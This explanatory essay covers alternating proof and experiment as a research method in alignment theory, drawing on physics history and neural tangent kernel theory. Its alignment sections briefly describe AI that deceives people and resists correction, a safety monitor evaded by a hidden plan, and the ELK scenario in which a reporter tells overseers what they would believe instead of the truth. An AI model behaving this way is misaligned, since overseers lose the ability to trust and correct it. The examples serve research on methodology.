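# Alternating proof and experiment as a research method in alignment theory

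## What the method is and what problem it is meant to solve

Alternating proof and experiment is a way of doing theoretical research in which a researcher derives a result, compares the result or its assumptions with the behaviour of a real system, and builds the next result only if the comparison goes well. Physicists have long worked this way. Some neural network theorists also do, as do a few groups in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend. The method guards against building a long series of correct proofs on a false early assumption, which checking the proofs would not reveal.

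### Neural networks and alignment

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers in it, which researchers call weights. It takes an input, such as an image or a piece of text, and passes it through a series of layers to an output, such as a label or a guess at the next word. Each layer multiplies the numbers that reach it by weights, adds up the products and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sums. The loss is a single number that measures how badly the outputs fit the data. Training starts from random weights and lowers the loss by repeating one small step: work out how the loss would change with each weight, then move every weight a little in the direction that reduces it. In symbols,

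θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η ∇L(θ(t)),

where θ stands for all the weights, L for the loss, ∇L for its slope with respect to each weight, and η for the size of the step. Take a network with a single weight w that outputs w times x, and one data point, x = 2, for which the right answer is 6. With squared error as the loss, L = (2w − 6)². At w = 1 the loss is 16 and the slope is −16, so a step with η = 0.1 moves w to 2.6 and the loss falls to 0.64. Large language models go through essentially the same procedure with billions of weights.

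Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that nothing about training a neural network is hidden. A researcher can record every weight and every value of the loss. Training is difficult to understand because the weights, the data and the training rule interact in too many ways to follow. But experiments are easy to run and repeat, which makes neural networks an unusually good subject for testing a theory as it develops.

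AISI's *The Alignment Project*, a funding programme of the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes the aim of alignment as making sure that powerful AI systems reliably do what people intend. Low loss doesn't guarantee this. It means that a network's outputs are good on the data the developers had, by the measure they chose, but the network can still behave badly elsewhere. In *My research methodology*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2021) calls an AI "egregiously misaligned" if it strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it. Many alignment theorists would like an argument that some training method cannot produce such a system.

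### Proofs, heuristic arguments, toy models and checks

An invented example helps distinguish the kinds of argument. One unit in a network receives 10,000 inputs, each either +1 or −1. The unit multiplies each input by that input's weight and adds the products. We want to know how large the sum is.

Before training, a theorist can prove the answer. Suppose the weights are random and independent, with an average of zero and a variance of 1/10,000, so that a typical weight has a size of about 0.01. The variance of the sum is then 10,000 × 1/10,000 = 1, whatever the inputs are. The size of the sum will usually be about 1 and almost never more than 4. This formal result follows with certainty from the assumptions, but it is only as reliable as they are.

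Training adjusts all the weights in response to the same data, so the assumptions may not hold afterward. A theorist might treat the weights as independent anyway and conclude that the sum is still about 1. That would be a heuristic argument, meaning a quantitative derivation that relies on an unproved simplification. Such arguments often give the right number, but nobody can tell from the derivation alone when they will.

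Another option is to replace the system with a toy model, one deliberately simplified so that a theorist can solve or test it exactly. For instance, removing the nonlinear functions between a network's layers leaves a "deep linear network", which Simon and colleagues count as one of the field's two workhorse models. Its weights still change in a complicated way during training, but it can learn only linear functions of its inputs, which rules out most of what real networks do. Any claim that a theorem about deep linear networks also applies to a language model therefore needs its own support.

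An empirical check is an experiment or measurement whose outcome could count against a formal result, its assumptions or its relevance. Training networks until one agrees with the theory is not a check, because the researcher ignores every result that disagrees.

Proofs give some feedback of their own. Lawrence Chan (2023), in *Touch reality as soon as possible (when doing machine learning research)*, advises newcomers to expose their ideas to correction early, and accepts that a formalism can do this if it is detailed enough to prove new and non-trivial theorems. Attempting a proof can show that an idea is muddled, but it can't show that a clear idea is false of actual networks.

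### Four kinds of check

Between a proof and the thing it is meant to be about lies a chain:

theorem → assumptions → test system → target system

The target system is the one the theory is ultimately meant to describe, and the test system is whatever the researcher can run today. The theorem follows logically from its assumptions, but researchers need evidence that it applies to the test system and that what they find there carries over to the target system.

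**Testing a prediction** checks the theorem and its assumptions together on the test system. In the example, the researcher trains a network, feeds it random inputs and measures the variance of the sum. A clear mismatch would show that some assumption fails, though not which one. A match is weaker evidence than it looks, because a failed assumption may barely change the variance. Suppose training has added 0.001 to every weight, a tenth of a typical weight's size. On random inputs, the variance rises from 1 to about 1.01, which few experimenters would notice. On an input of all +1s, the shifts add up across all 10,000 weights and move the sum by 10, far outside the range the theorem allows.

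**Testing an assumption** checks whether the assumptions hold in the test system. Here the researcher examines the weights instead of the sum. Their average should be zero, with a chance error of about 0.0001. The measured average is about 0.001, ten times the chance error, so the problem that the first experiment missed is obvious.

**Competing against a baseline** means checking whether the theorem is useful on the test system. A correct prediction may be no better than the estimate a researcher would get by running the network on a thousand inputs and averaging the outputs. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that Christiano founded, compares its theoretical work with this baseline. ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* states the principle that, for any network architecture and any degree of precision, there should be a way to estimate behaviour from the weights that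 does at least as well as random sampling.

**Replicating a result** helps check the test system itself, since a measurement from one network in one laboratory may depend on a quirk of the set-up. Chan learned this at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, on a project that relied on Bayesian neural networks, which keep a range of probable values for each weight. Published results looked impressive, but the project failed after several months. A colleague later found that many of the published algorithms, including the one Chan had used, often failed on simple four-dimensional problems, so an afternoon of testing on a toy problem might have saved Chan those months.

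Replicating results on networks of different sizes and designs also provides most of the evidence for the last link, that findings from the test system hold for the target system. Researchers cannot test this link directly until the target system exists, and they disagree about how much the indirect evidence is worth.

### Towers of abstraction

A tower of abstraction is a body of theory in which each result rests on earlier ones and none has been tested against what it describes. The invented example would need only two more layers of results to become one.

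A theorist assumes that trained weights are independent and proves that their sum almost always lies between −4 and 4. A colleague uses this result to prove that a safety monitor that reads the sum only within that range misses almost nothing. A third theorist builds on this to prove that no monitored network can carry out a hidden plan. All three proofs are valid, but the third result is worthless because a network with the small shared shift in its weights can produce a sum of 10 on the right input, which is outside the range the monitor reads. Referees who checked only the mathematics would pass all three papers, and other theorists could then build on them.

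When theory loses touch with practice, usually nobody has made a visible mistake. *Closing the Loop*, an essay on computer science research, describes abstract work that drifts away from its original problems and becomes more elaborate as the easy questions run out, until there is no realistic prospect of applying it. *Is theory good or bad for AI safety?* describes similar "elegance traps", which often catch good theorists whose early results were useful but who then extend their one programme far past the point where it yields anything new. The same essay notes that Dirac and Cantor followed their sense of elegance and were right, though the people around them were slow to understand. It also suggests that more effort on testing and explaining such ideas could have brought the breakthroughs sooner.

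### Why alignment theory is exposed

In most sciences, evidence eventually contradicts a theory built on a mistake. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a medium called the luminiferous aether, until Michelson and Morley's experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 forced them to give it up. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, use this case to show how repeated attempts correct errors of judgement that individual scientists miss, but argue that alignment cannot rely on the same process.

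The AI that most worries alignment researchers is more capable than any they can examine and may not exist yet, so they study proxies such as tests of honesty, models deliberately trained to misbehave, and probes of a network's internal state. Someone must then judge what the results imply about the more capable AI. Bowkis and colleagues call a task "crisp" when experts can reliably agree on whether the answer is correct, and "fuzzy" when they cannot. Proving a theorem is crisp, but deciding what it implies for a future AI is fuzzy, and improving the proof does not change that.

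The other reason is that a failure may not be repeatable. Nobody can put a very capable AI in a position to do serious harm to see whether it does. If researchers wrongly conclude that a system is safe and its developers deploy it, the correction may come too late to help. More results don't necessarily help either, because many of them share methods and assumptions, so ten papers that all treat weights as independent all make the same error.

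Some theorists conclude that experiments have little to offer them. In *Agent foundations*, Alex Altair (2025) takes this view of agent foundations, the mathematical study of goal-directed systems in general, because powerful agents do not exist yet and so there is nothing to experiment on. An anonymous commenter objected that humans and present-day AI models are both agents to some degree, and that a theory of agency that tells us nothing about either gives us little reason to trust it about the first powerful AI. Another commenter, aysja, replied that many basic concepts were worked out from first principles, including Einstein's account of simultaneity and the Turing machine. The first commenter answered that such ideas had lasted because scientists later compared them with experiments. That seems right about relativity but less so about Turing machines, since much of their theory is mathematics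 about a definition. It is still an open question whether agency has an equally good definition.

### Experiment alone, and thought alone

Although untested theory is risky, researchers still need theory to help them choose experiments. *Alignment needs empirical evidence* (2022) makes a strong historical case for evidence, arguing that most fields have made dismal progress without a constant supply of it and that solving alignment in advance by reasoning alone is very unlikely to work. But an experimenter could feed random inputs to the unit in the example for a year, measure a variance of 1.01 every time, and have no reason to try the input made up of +1s. They would find that reason by writing down the assumption of independence and asking what would break it.

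Chan describes researchers who trust results but refuse to form any model of why they occur, and who end up in something close to blind search. The worry is more serious for safety. *You Are What You Eat* (2025), a position paper on how training data shape what networks learn, warns against expecting a shallow, empirical understanding of how AI systems develop to be enough. Resolution, a nonprofit founded in 2026 to combine alignment theory with experiment, similarly complains that most work at AI companies uses methods that work but give little insight into when they will stop working. Its founders see theory and experiment as two different ways to filter out false progress. They expect their theorems to be about simplified settings, so an experiment could add something even to a formal proof.

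In 2021, Christiano also alternated, but between two kinds of thinking. *My research methodology* describes how he would "think of a plausible alignment algorithm", then "think of a plausible story about how it fails", and then return to the first step. One plausible story is enough to reject the algorithm, even if the story is unlikely. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) turns this cycle into a game between a "builder" and a "breaker", and applies it to an imaginary AI that guards a diamond.

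The AI controls the locks and alarms, and predicts what a camera will show after each plan it considers. Some plans would swap the diamond for a fake that looks perfect on camera. The builder proposes adding a "reporter" to the network, a part that answers questions about what is really happening, and training it on cases simple enough for people to know the answers. The breaker describes a reporter that has instead learned to predict what a person watching the video would say. Both reporters give the same answers on the simple cases and so have the same loss, so training could produce either. The builder may try to show that the breaker's scenario is implausible. If that fails, the builder must abandon the proposal and make a new one.

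A story about how an algorithm fails can also be refuted. In one of Christiano's examples, an AI understands the world by simulating it at the level of atoms. He then notices that the simulation would have to include the computer that runs it, which is impossible. He changes the story to use a less detailed simulation, and the objection to the algorithm still holds. When the researcher Rohin Shah asked how compelling a story must be before it counts, Christiano answered that he treats one as plausible until something shows otherwise.

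This reasoning is fast because nobody has to wait for a training run, and it deals with the target system itself, whereas an experiment has to use a stand-in. But researchers have only their own sense of what is plausible to correct them. They may reject a method over a failure that would never happen, or keep one because nobody thought of the real failure. A theorist who proves that an algorithm is slow on a certain graph can specify the graph completely, but Christiano concedes that no one can specify a story about the world that fully.

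He did not mean thought to replace experiment. He put the chance of finding a strategy with no plausible failure story at 25 to 50 per cent, did not expect a literal proof of safety even then, and thought there would eventually be orders of magnitude more practical work than theory. He left some questions to measurement from the start, such as whether an aligned system would cost 1.01 times as much as an unaligned one or 101 times. He also wanted theory and applied work to proceed together, partly because experiments might reveal something nobody had thought of. But he would test an algorithm of his own only once it was precise and he had ruled out every failure story for it. A researcher who alternates proof and experiment runs the first test much earlier, even if it covers only a single assumption.

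## Physics: critical exponents and spin glasses

Deep learning theorists often cite physics as the model for how theory and experiment should work together. Two episodes in the physics of fluids and magnets have long enough records that we can follow the checks one at a time. In the first, on critical exponents, measurements showed that a popular theory gave a wrong number, but physicists took some seventy years to explain the error. In the second, on spin glasses, theorists caught an error without measuring any material, because their solution contradicted itself.

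### Mean-field theory and the exponent 1/2

Heat a liquid and its vapour in a sealed vessel and the liquid becomes less dense while the vapour becomes denser. At a critical temperature T_c the two densities meet and the surface between them disappears. A magnet loses its magnetization at a critical temperature in much the same way. Physicists call the quantity that falls to zero (the difference in density, or the magnetization) the order parameter. Just below T_c it follows a power law,

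m ∝ t^β, where t = 1 − T/T_c,

and β is one of several critical exponents. Its value makes a large difference. If the constant of proportionality is 1, then at a temperature one thousandth below T_c the order parameter is 0.03 for β = 1/2, 0.10 for β = 1/3 and 0.42 for β = 1/8.

The early theories of van der Waals for fluids and Weiss for magnets, and the general version that Landau published in 1937, all give β = 1/2. Physicists call them mean-field theories. The magnetic version is the easiest to follow. Picture the magnet as a grid of spins, tiny magnets that point up (+1) or down (−1), each of which tends to line up with its neighbours. The theory replaces the neighbours of each spin with the average m over the whole magnet, which leads to the equation

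m = tanh(m T_c/T).

For small x, tanh x is about x − x³/3. Putting this into the equation gives m² ≈ 3t near T_c, so m grows as the square root of t. This argument is heuristic because it leaves out the way neighbouring spins fluctuate together, and nobody had shown that the omission was harmless. It also gives the same exponent, 1/2, for every material and any number of dimensions.

Measurements of fluids near the critical point had disagreed with mean-field theory since about 1900. Leo Kadanoff, a physicist who later helped solve the problem, recounts in *Theories of Matter* (2010) that Verschaffelt found this conflict in his data and stressed it. In 1945 Guggenheim compared seven fluids and fitted them with an exponent of 1/3. He also found that they all followed nearly the same curve once he scaled each by its own critical values.

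Neither result led to a better theory. Guggenheim dismissed van der Waals's equation as having "little or no value", while Kamerlingh Onnes, working earlier on the same problem, had kept it despite doubts about its accuracy. Neither concluded that matter near a critical point needed its own theory. They could not tell from the mismatch which assumption had failed.

### An exact solution in two dimensions

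The Ising model is a toy model of a magnet. Its spins sit on a regular grid, and only nearest neighbours interact. The energy is

E = −J Σ sᵢsⱼ,

where the sum runs over neighbouring pairs and J is the strength of the interaction. Ernst Ising showed in the 1920s that a one-dimensional chain of such spins never becomes magnetic at any temperature above zero. In 1944 Lars Onsager solved the model exactly on a two-dimensional square grid and proved that it has a phase transition. He also found that the heat capacity grows without limit as the temperature approaches T_c, where mean-field theory has only a jump.

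Onsager's paper did not include the magnetization. He wrote a formula for it on a blackboard at a Cornell conference in 1948, as *The Survival of Ernst Ising and the Struggle to Solve His Model* (2022) relates, and announced it again in Florence the next year, both times without a proof. The formula is

M = (1 − sinh⁻⁴ 2K)^(1/8), with K = J/kT,

where k is Boltzmann's constant. At the critical temperature sinh 2K equals 1. Just below it the bracket is proportional to t, so β is 1/8. C. N. Yang published a derivation in 1952. According to *Professor C. N. Yang and Statistical Mechanics* (2010), it took him almost six months of work off and on, and he nearly gave up several times.

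Even then, the proof had a gap. According to *Toeplitz matrices and Toeplitz determinants under the impetus of the Ising model* (2012), Schultz, Mattis and Lieb pointed out in 1964 that Onsager and Yang had each computed a quantity that need not equal the magnetization as physicists define it. Mathematicians later showed that the definitions agree.

Defenders of mean-field theory could dismiss the fluid data by blaming impurities or saying that nobody had measured close enough to the critical point. Neither objection applied to the exact solution of the Ising model, which has no impurities and whose formula holds all the way to T_c. Here a formal result served as an empirical check by providing evidence against an unproved simplification. The solution showed that an exponent could depend on the number of dimensions, which mean-field theory did not allow. However, it did not explain the fluid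 data, since its exponent of 1/8 is no closer to the measured 1/3 than the mean-field value of 1/2 is.

### The renormalization group

Two more exponents are needed for the next step. The correlation length ξ is the distance over which spins fluctuate together, and it grows as t^(−ν) near the critical point. The response of the magnet to a weak outside field grows as t^(−γ). In 1965 Ben Widom proposed scaling laws that connect the exponents. One consequence of such laws is

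2β + γ = dν,

where d is the number of dimensions. The two-dimensional Ising values are β = 1/8, γ = 7/4 and ν = 1, and both sides come to 2. The mean-field values are 1/2, 1 and 1/2, which satisfy the equation only if d = 4.

The next year Kadanoff explained Widom's laws by grouping spins into blocks and treating each block as a single larger spin. Wegner (2016), in *In memory of Leo P. Kadanoff*, counts the laws and Kadanoff's explanation as two important steps toward understanding the field, but they did not convince everyone. *Conformal bootstrap* (2025) reprints a 1970 discussion in which the physicist T. T. Wu said there was now experimental evidence, as well as theoretical arguments, against the scaling laws.

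In 1971 Kenneth Wilson turned the block idea into a method of calculation, the renormalization group. *The Renormalization Group and Critical Phenomena* (Wilson, 1982) presents it as a way to handle problems that involve many length scales at once. A theorist replaces each block of spins with one spin, works out which forces between the blocks would give the same large-scale behaviour, shrinks the picture so the blocks are the size of the original spins, and repeats. At exactly the critical temperature, the forces settle to values that no longer change, called a fixed point.

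Away from the critical temperature, the deviation t grows in each round. If the blocks are b spins wide, t is multiplied by b^y for some number y, while the correlation length, counted in blocks, shrinks by a factor of b. So

ξ(b^y t) = ξ(t)/b,

and the power law that satisfies this has ν = 1/y. For the group of transitions that includes superfluid helium, Hasenbusch (2025), in *Eliminating leading and subleading corrections to scaling*, obtained y = 1.48872 from computer simulations. Doubling the width of the blocks therefore multiplies the deviation by about 2.8, and ν is 0.6717.

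Most other details of the forces fade as the rounds go on. Systems made of quite different materials can therefore reach the same fixed point and share the same exponents, which explains why Guggenheim's seven fluids behaved alike. Physicists say such systems belong to the same universality class.

To get numbers, Wilson and Michael Fisher treated the number of dimensions as adjustable and expanded in ε = 4 − d. For the Ising class, which includes ordinary fluids, the start of the series is

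β ≈ 1/2 − ε/6.

In four dimensions, ε is zero and the mean-field value is right. In three, ε is 1 and β is about 1/3, as Guggenheim had found; modern calculations give 0.326. The new theory corrected mean-field theory and showed that neglecting fluctuations starts to matter below four dimensions.

Wilson's argument was heuristic, not a proof. The series in ε diverges as terms are added, so theorists have to resum it, and Hasenbusch notes that the error they quote depends on their judgement. Physicists accepted the argument largely because it worked. Rychkov (2020), in *Conformal bootstrap and the λ-point specific heat experimental anomaly*, recalls that many measurements in the 1970s and 1980s verified it. When the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences announced Wilson's Nobel Prize, it credited his 1971 papers with "a complete theoretical description of the behavior close to the critical point",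 according to *Wilson wins Nobel prize for theory of critical phenomena* (Physics Today, 1982).

### Measuring helium in orbit

Few of those measurements were precise enough to test the theory severely. Liquid helium offered the best chance of one that was. Below about 2.17 kelvin, helium becomes a superfluid, which flows without friction. This transition belongs to a different class from that of ordinary fluids, with ν about 0.67 instead of 0.63, as *Bootstrap and Amplitudes* (2020) explains. Near the transition, the heat capacity varies as |t|^(−α), and the theory requires α = 2 − 3ν. For helium, α is slightly negative, so the heat capacity peaks sharply but does not diverge, as *Critical dynamics of the superfluid phase transition in Model F* (2026) notes when comparing helium with the Ising class.

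Gravity limits how precisely α can be measured on Earth. The pressure in liquid helium increases with depth, and the transition temperature depends on pressure, so it varies by about 1.3 millionths of a kelvin per centimetre of depth. A shallower container reduces this variation, but keeping it to a billionth of a kelvin would take a layer about a hundredth of a millimetre thick. Near the transition, the correlation length grows so large that such a thin layer no longer behaves like bulk liquid.

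Lipa, Nissen and colleagues took the experiment into orbit on a space shuttle in 1992 and reported the results in *Specific Heat of Liquid Helium in Zero Gravity very near the Lambda Point* (2003). The coolant lasted about ten days. They sealed the helium in a copper sphere, gave it 876 small pulses of heat and measured how much each one warmed it. Particles from space struck the thermometers about once a second and made them five to eight times noisier than on the ground. Even so, the team measured the heat capacity at temperatures as close as two billionths of a kelvin to the transition.

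Lipa and colleagues measured α = −0.0127 ± 0.0003. This fell between two theoretical estimates of the time, −0.0113 and −0.0146, so they took it as support for the renormalization group. They added that the measurement would provide a very good test if theorists could settle which estimate was right.

Theorists did so over the next two decades, and the measurement no longer fits. A combination of simulation and series calculations in 2006 gave ν = 0.6717, which corresponds to an α of about −0.015. Later simulations agreed. But all of them used lattice models and had to correct for the lattice's finite size, so they could conceivably have shared an error.

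The conformal bootstrap provided another kind of check, without a lattice or simulation. At the critical point, the correlation between four fluctuating quantities can be calculated by pairing them in different ways, and every pairing must give the same answer. Most combinations of exponents violate this condition. A computer excludes them and leaves a small region that contains the true values. *Carving out OPE space and precise O(2) model critical exponents* (Chester, Landry and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to helium's universality class, using about a million processor hours.

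| Source | Method | ν | α = 2 − 3ν |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipa and colleagues | heat capacity of helium in orbit | 0.6709 ± 0.0001 | −0.0127 ± 0.0003 |
| Chester and colleagues | conformal bootstrap | 0.67175 ± 0.00010 | −0.0153 ± 0.0003 |
| Hasenbusch | simulation | 0.67172 ± 0.00002 | −0.0152 ± 0.0001 |

The measured value of ν differs from the bootstrap value by eight times the measurement's quoted error. Rychkov regards the bootstrap result as final for the theoretical value, because adding more conditions can shrink the allowed region but cannot move it. The result rests on assumptions that he considers reasonable, but nobody has derived them from the basic laws of statistical mechanics. The relation between α and ν could also fail, though he thinks this extremely unlikely. Renormalization-group calculations cannot settle which value is right, since Hasenbusch lists one that gives 0.6708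 ± 0.0004 and another that gives 0.6716 ± 0.0006.

Most specialists now suspect the experiment, but nobody has found an error in it. *New Developments in the Numerical Conformal Bootstrap* (2023) calls the controversy "resolved", but this is true only of the theoretical value. The thermometer calibration is one possible source of error. An earlier analysis of the same flight gave −0.0105 ± 0.0004, and Lipa and colleagues attribute about 90 per cent of the change to a better calibration formula. That change is almost as large as the remaining gap between experiment and theory.

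The choice of fitting formula matters less, since one alternative moved α only to −0.0132, less than a quarter of the way to the simulated value. *Interpretation of experimental data near lambda-transition point in liquid helium* argues that the data also allow a logarithmic correction that the standard formula omits. Rychkov reports that two physicists who examined the public data found no problem with the fit. But refitting published heat capacities would not reveal a fault in the calibration used to produce them.

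Other experiments have not settled the question. Hasenbusch cites a 1984 measurement based on the speed of second sound, a temperature wave in the superfluid. It gave 0.6717 ± 0.0004, which agrees with theory. But Lipa and colleagues cite two later experiments of the same type that gave lower values, 0.6705 and 0.6702, and suspect that both quoted errors are too small.

In September 2026, Paquiez, Dupuy and colleagues tested the same universality class with about 2,600 ultracold helium atoms held in a lattice of laser light (*Universal scaling of fluctuations and correlations across the superfluid transition*). They found β = 0.34 ± 0.01 and ν = 0.65 ± 0.08. Both values agree with theory, but the uncertainty in ν is a hundred times the disagreement between theory and the orbital experiment. Lipa and colleagues warned in 2003 that the cost of the orbital experiment made an independent repeat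 unlikely for a long time, and in 2025 Hasenbusch was still asking for a reanalysis or a new experiment.

### A spin glass with negative entropy

A spin glass is a magnetic alloy, such as copper with a little manganese, in which some pairs of spins tend to align and others, chosen at random, tend to point in opposite directions. Often no arrangement of the spins satisfies every pair. For example, if three spins each tend to point opposite to the other two, at least one pair cannot do so.

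In 1975 Edwards and Anderson proposed a model of such alloys on a lattice. The same year, David Sherrington and Scott Kirkpatrick introduced a simpler one that they expected to be easier to solve, as *A Friendly Tutorial on Mean-Field Spin Glass Techniques for Non-Physicists* (2022) explains. In the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model every spin interacts with every other, however far apart they are:

E = −(1/√N) Σ gᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ,

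where N is the number of spins, the sum runs over all pairs and each gᵢⱼ is a random number with an average of zero and a variance of 1.

To find how the model behaves at a given temperature, a theorist needs the average of log Z over the random interactions. Z is a sum over all 2^N arrangements that gives the most weight to those with low energy. The average of the logarithm is hard to calculate. The average of Zⁿ for a whole number n is much easier, because Zⁿ describes n copies, or replicas, of the system with the same interactions. The replica method relies on the identity

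log Z = lim (Zⁿ − 1)/n as n → 0.

The theorist finds a formula for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, then uses it as if n could shrink to zero. No theorem justified this step. Sherrington and Kirkpatrick also assumed that every pair of replicas has the same overlap, which is the product of a spin's values in the two replicas, averaged over all spins. The assumption seemed safe because the replicas are identical by construction.

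Their solution is correct at high temperatures, but at absolute zero it gives an entropy of about −0.16 per spin. Entropy here is the logarithm of the number of arrangements available to the system, and there is always at least one, so entropy cannot be negative. The solution also put the lowest possible energy at about −0.80 per spin, while simulations found about −0.76.

The energies alone might not have persuaded anyone. A computer search that misses the best arrangement gives too high an energy, so a sceptic could have blamed the simulation for the 5 per cent gap. Simulation error could not explain the negative entropy, which Sherrington and Kirkpatrick noticed themselves.

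No measurement could have exposed this error, because no real material has spins that all interact equally with one another. For fluids, measurement did expose the error in mean-field theory. The theory has no such contradiction at the critical point, so a theorist who checked only its consistency there could have kept the exponent 1/2 indefinitely.

Like Guggenheim's exponent, the negative entropy did not show which assumption was wrong. It could have been the limit n → 0 or the assumption that the overlaps were equal. In 1978 de Almeida and Thouless tested the second assumption directly by letting the overlaps differ slightly, and found that the solution was unstable to such differences at low temperatures. *A Constructive Proof of the Spherical Parisi Formula* (2023) credits this work and a 1977 paper by Thouless, Anderson and Palmer with showing that the assumption of equal overlaps could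 not be correct at low temperatures.

### Parisi's solution and its proof

In 1979 Giorgio Parisi modified the replica method by dropping the assumption that all pairs of replicas have the same overlap. He divided the replicas into groups, with one overlap for pairs in the same group and another for pairs in different groups. This changed the entropy at absolute zero from −0.16 to about −0.01 and the energy from −0.80 to about −0.765. He then divided the groups into smaller groups, and so on. In the limit of infinitely many divisions, the entropy is zero and the energy is about −0.763. Physicists call this division of the replicas replica symmetry breaking. They interpret it to mean that a spin glass has many low-energy states, related like members of a family tree, and that two copies of the system may settle into different ones.

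Physicists normally find the state of a system by minimizing its free energy, the quantity calculated from log Z, but Parisi's recipe required him to maximize his expression. The justification offered was algebraic: n replicas form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and this number is negative when n is between 0 and 1. Simulations of the model agreed with his results, but Parisi concedes in his *Nobel Lecture* (2023) that nobody had any idea how to prove the formula. *Talagrand's mathematical journey to the Abel Prize 2024* (2024) describes the solution as exact but not rigorous.

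For more than twenty years, rigorous results covered only parts of the problem. Chatterjee (2026), in *Michel Talagrand and the Rigorous Theory of Mean Field Spin Glasses*, counts results for high temperatures among the early milestones. Then, in 2003, Francesco Guerra published an approach that did not use replicas. He constructed a continuous family of systems, from one that is easy to solve to the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model, and calculated how the free energy changes along the way. Apart from terms he could calculate, the change always has the same sign. Parisi's expression therefore never exceeds the true free energy, whatever overlaps one puts into it. This makes the largest value the best estimate, which explained why Parisi had to maximize.

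Michel Talagrand proved the other half, that the true free energy is no larger than Parisi's value. He announced the result within months of Guerra's and published the full paper in 2006. Dmitry Panchenko later proved that the states do form a family tree, and this led to a second proof, which Parisi considers closer to physical intuition.

The proofs removed the doubt about the limit n → 0, which simulations of a few hundred or a few thousand spins could not have removed completely, and explained why a rule that already worked was correct. They did not change the energy or any other number that Parisi had calculated. Parts of his picture still needed proof. Mathematicians have since shown that the groups within groups go on without end at absolute zero, and *Full replica symmetry breaking in the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model* (2026) is one of several papers from that year on the model's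 structure at other temperatures.

### Real spin glasses in three dimensions

Talagrand's theorem is about the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model, in which spins interact regardless of distance. In a real alloy, spins interact far more strongly with those nearby. Because it ignores distance, the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model is a mean-field model too, and mean-field theory gives the wrong exponents for ordinary magnets in three dimensions. The theorem doesn't settle whether Parisi's picture applies to three-dimensional spin glasses, and physicists have argued about that for some forty years.

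The main alternative is the droplet theory of Fisher and Huse and of Bray and Moore. It holds that a spin glass at low temperature has only two basic states, and that reversing every spin in one gives the other. Other arrangements differ from these two by compact regions of reversed spins, called droplets, and the energy needed to create a droplet depends on its size. *Spin Glasses* (2025), a review of the field, describes the controversy as still active. *On the true low-energy excitations of the three-dimensional spin glass* (2026) identifies four competing scenarios and concludes that data from materials such as copper-manganese are crucial but incomplete. Real spin glasses change so slowly at low temperatures that a laboratory sample never reaches equilibrium, the state most of the theory describes.

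Simulations can get closer to equilibrium, but only in small systems. Bernaschi and Fernández (2026), in *Low energy excitations in a long prism geometry*, partly avoided this limit by simulating prisms up to 24 spins across and effectively infinite in length. The exponent they measured for the correlation length agrees with replica symmetry breaking, though they say only that the method "holds promise" for deciding between the theories. Wang (October 2026), in *Chaos picture of spin glasses*, proposed that the two theories can be reconciled. In this account, droplets of different sizes freeze progressively as the temperature falls, and many states can coexist without contradicting the droplet theory.

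## The neural tangent kernel and infinitely wide networks

Physicists often simplify a system by assuming it has infinitely many parts, because an average over many parts fluctuates less than an average over a few. In 2018, theorists found that the same assumption makes neural network training solvable. As the number of neurons in each layer (its width) grows without bound, the network's outputs come to follow a linear equation whose coefficients stay fixed throughout training. Over the next few years, researchers tested this result on real networks, worked out what it left unexplained, and found a different infinite-width limit that engineers now use to choose settings for large models.

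### Deriving the kernel

Take a network with one number x as input, one hidden layer of n neurons and one output:

f(x) = (1/√n) Σ vᵢ φ(uᵢx).

Here uᵢ is the weight into neuron i, vᵢ is the weight out of it, φ is the nonlinear function, and the sum runs over the neurons. The weights start as independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. The factor 1/√n keeps the output about the same size however many neurons there are.

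Training lowers the average squared error on N data points,

L = (1/2N) Σ (f(xⱼ) − yⱼ)²,

where yⱼ is the right answer for xⱼ. If the steps are very small, the weights θ change smoothly at the rate −∇L. By the chain rule, the output on any input x then changes at the rate

df(x)/dt = −(1/N) Σ K(x, xⱼ)(f(xⱼ) − yⱼ), with K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′).

The neural tangent kernel (NTK), K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′), measures how much a training step on x′ changes the network's output on x. Here ∇f(x) lists the slope of the output on x with respect to each weight. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) named the kernel in *Neural Tangent Kernel*.

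This equation holds for a network of any width, but it is hard to use because K depends on the weights, which keep changing. In the one-layer network the slopes are φ(uᵢx)/√n for vᵢ and vᵢxφ′(uᵢx)/√n for uᵢ. Multiplying and adding them gives

K(x, x′) = (1/n) Σ [φ(uᵢx)φ(uᵢx′) + vᵢ²xx′φ′(uᵢx)φ′(uᵢx′)].

So K is an average over n neurons. Since the weights start out random and independent, the law of large numbers makes this average approach a fixed value as n grows, whatever the random start.

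Training hardly changes the kernel of a very wide network. With n neurons, the slope of the output with respect to each weight contains the factor 1/√n, so each weight moves by only about 1/√n before the error is gone, and each term in the average that makes up the kernel changes by a similarly small amount. With 10,000 neurons, a weight of typical size 1 moves by about 0.01. The output still changes by an ordinary amount, because each neuron contributes a change of about 1/√n × 1/√n = 1/n and the n contributions add up instead of cancelling.

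Jacot and colleagues proved that K approaches a fixed value and stays there for networks with any number of layers. Their proof needs a smooth nonlinear function and takes the widths of the layers to infinity one after another.

### Why each part of the error decays exponentially

Write r for the list of errors on the N training points and H for the N × N table of the values K(xᵢ, xⱼ)/N. With K fixed, the errors obey

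dr/dt = −Hr.

Each eigenvector of H is a pattern of error that H multiplies by a number λ, its eigenvalue. Under this equation, the part of the error with that pattern shrinks as e^(−λt), independently of the rest.

For 512 images of handwritten digits, Jacot and colleagues calculated that the two largest eigenvalues were 0.0457 and 0.00108. The first error pattern, which has the larger eigenvalue, is nearly the same for every image, so removing it mostly corrects the average output. The second varies from image to image. At training time t = 100, about 1 per cent of the first pattern and 90 per cent of the second remain. The second takes until about t = 4,300 to shrink to 1 per cent. Patterns with very small eigenvalues are often mostly noise, which gives a theoretical reason for the common practice of stopping training early.

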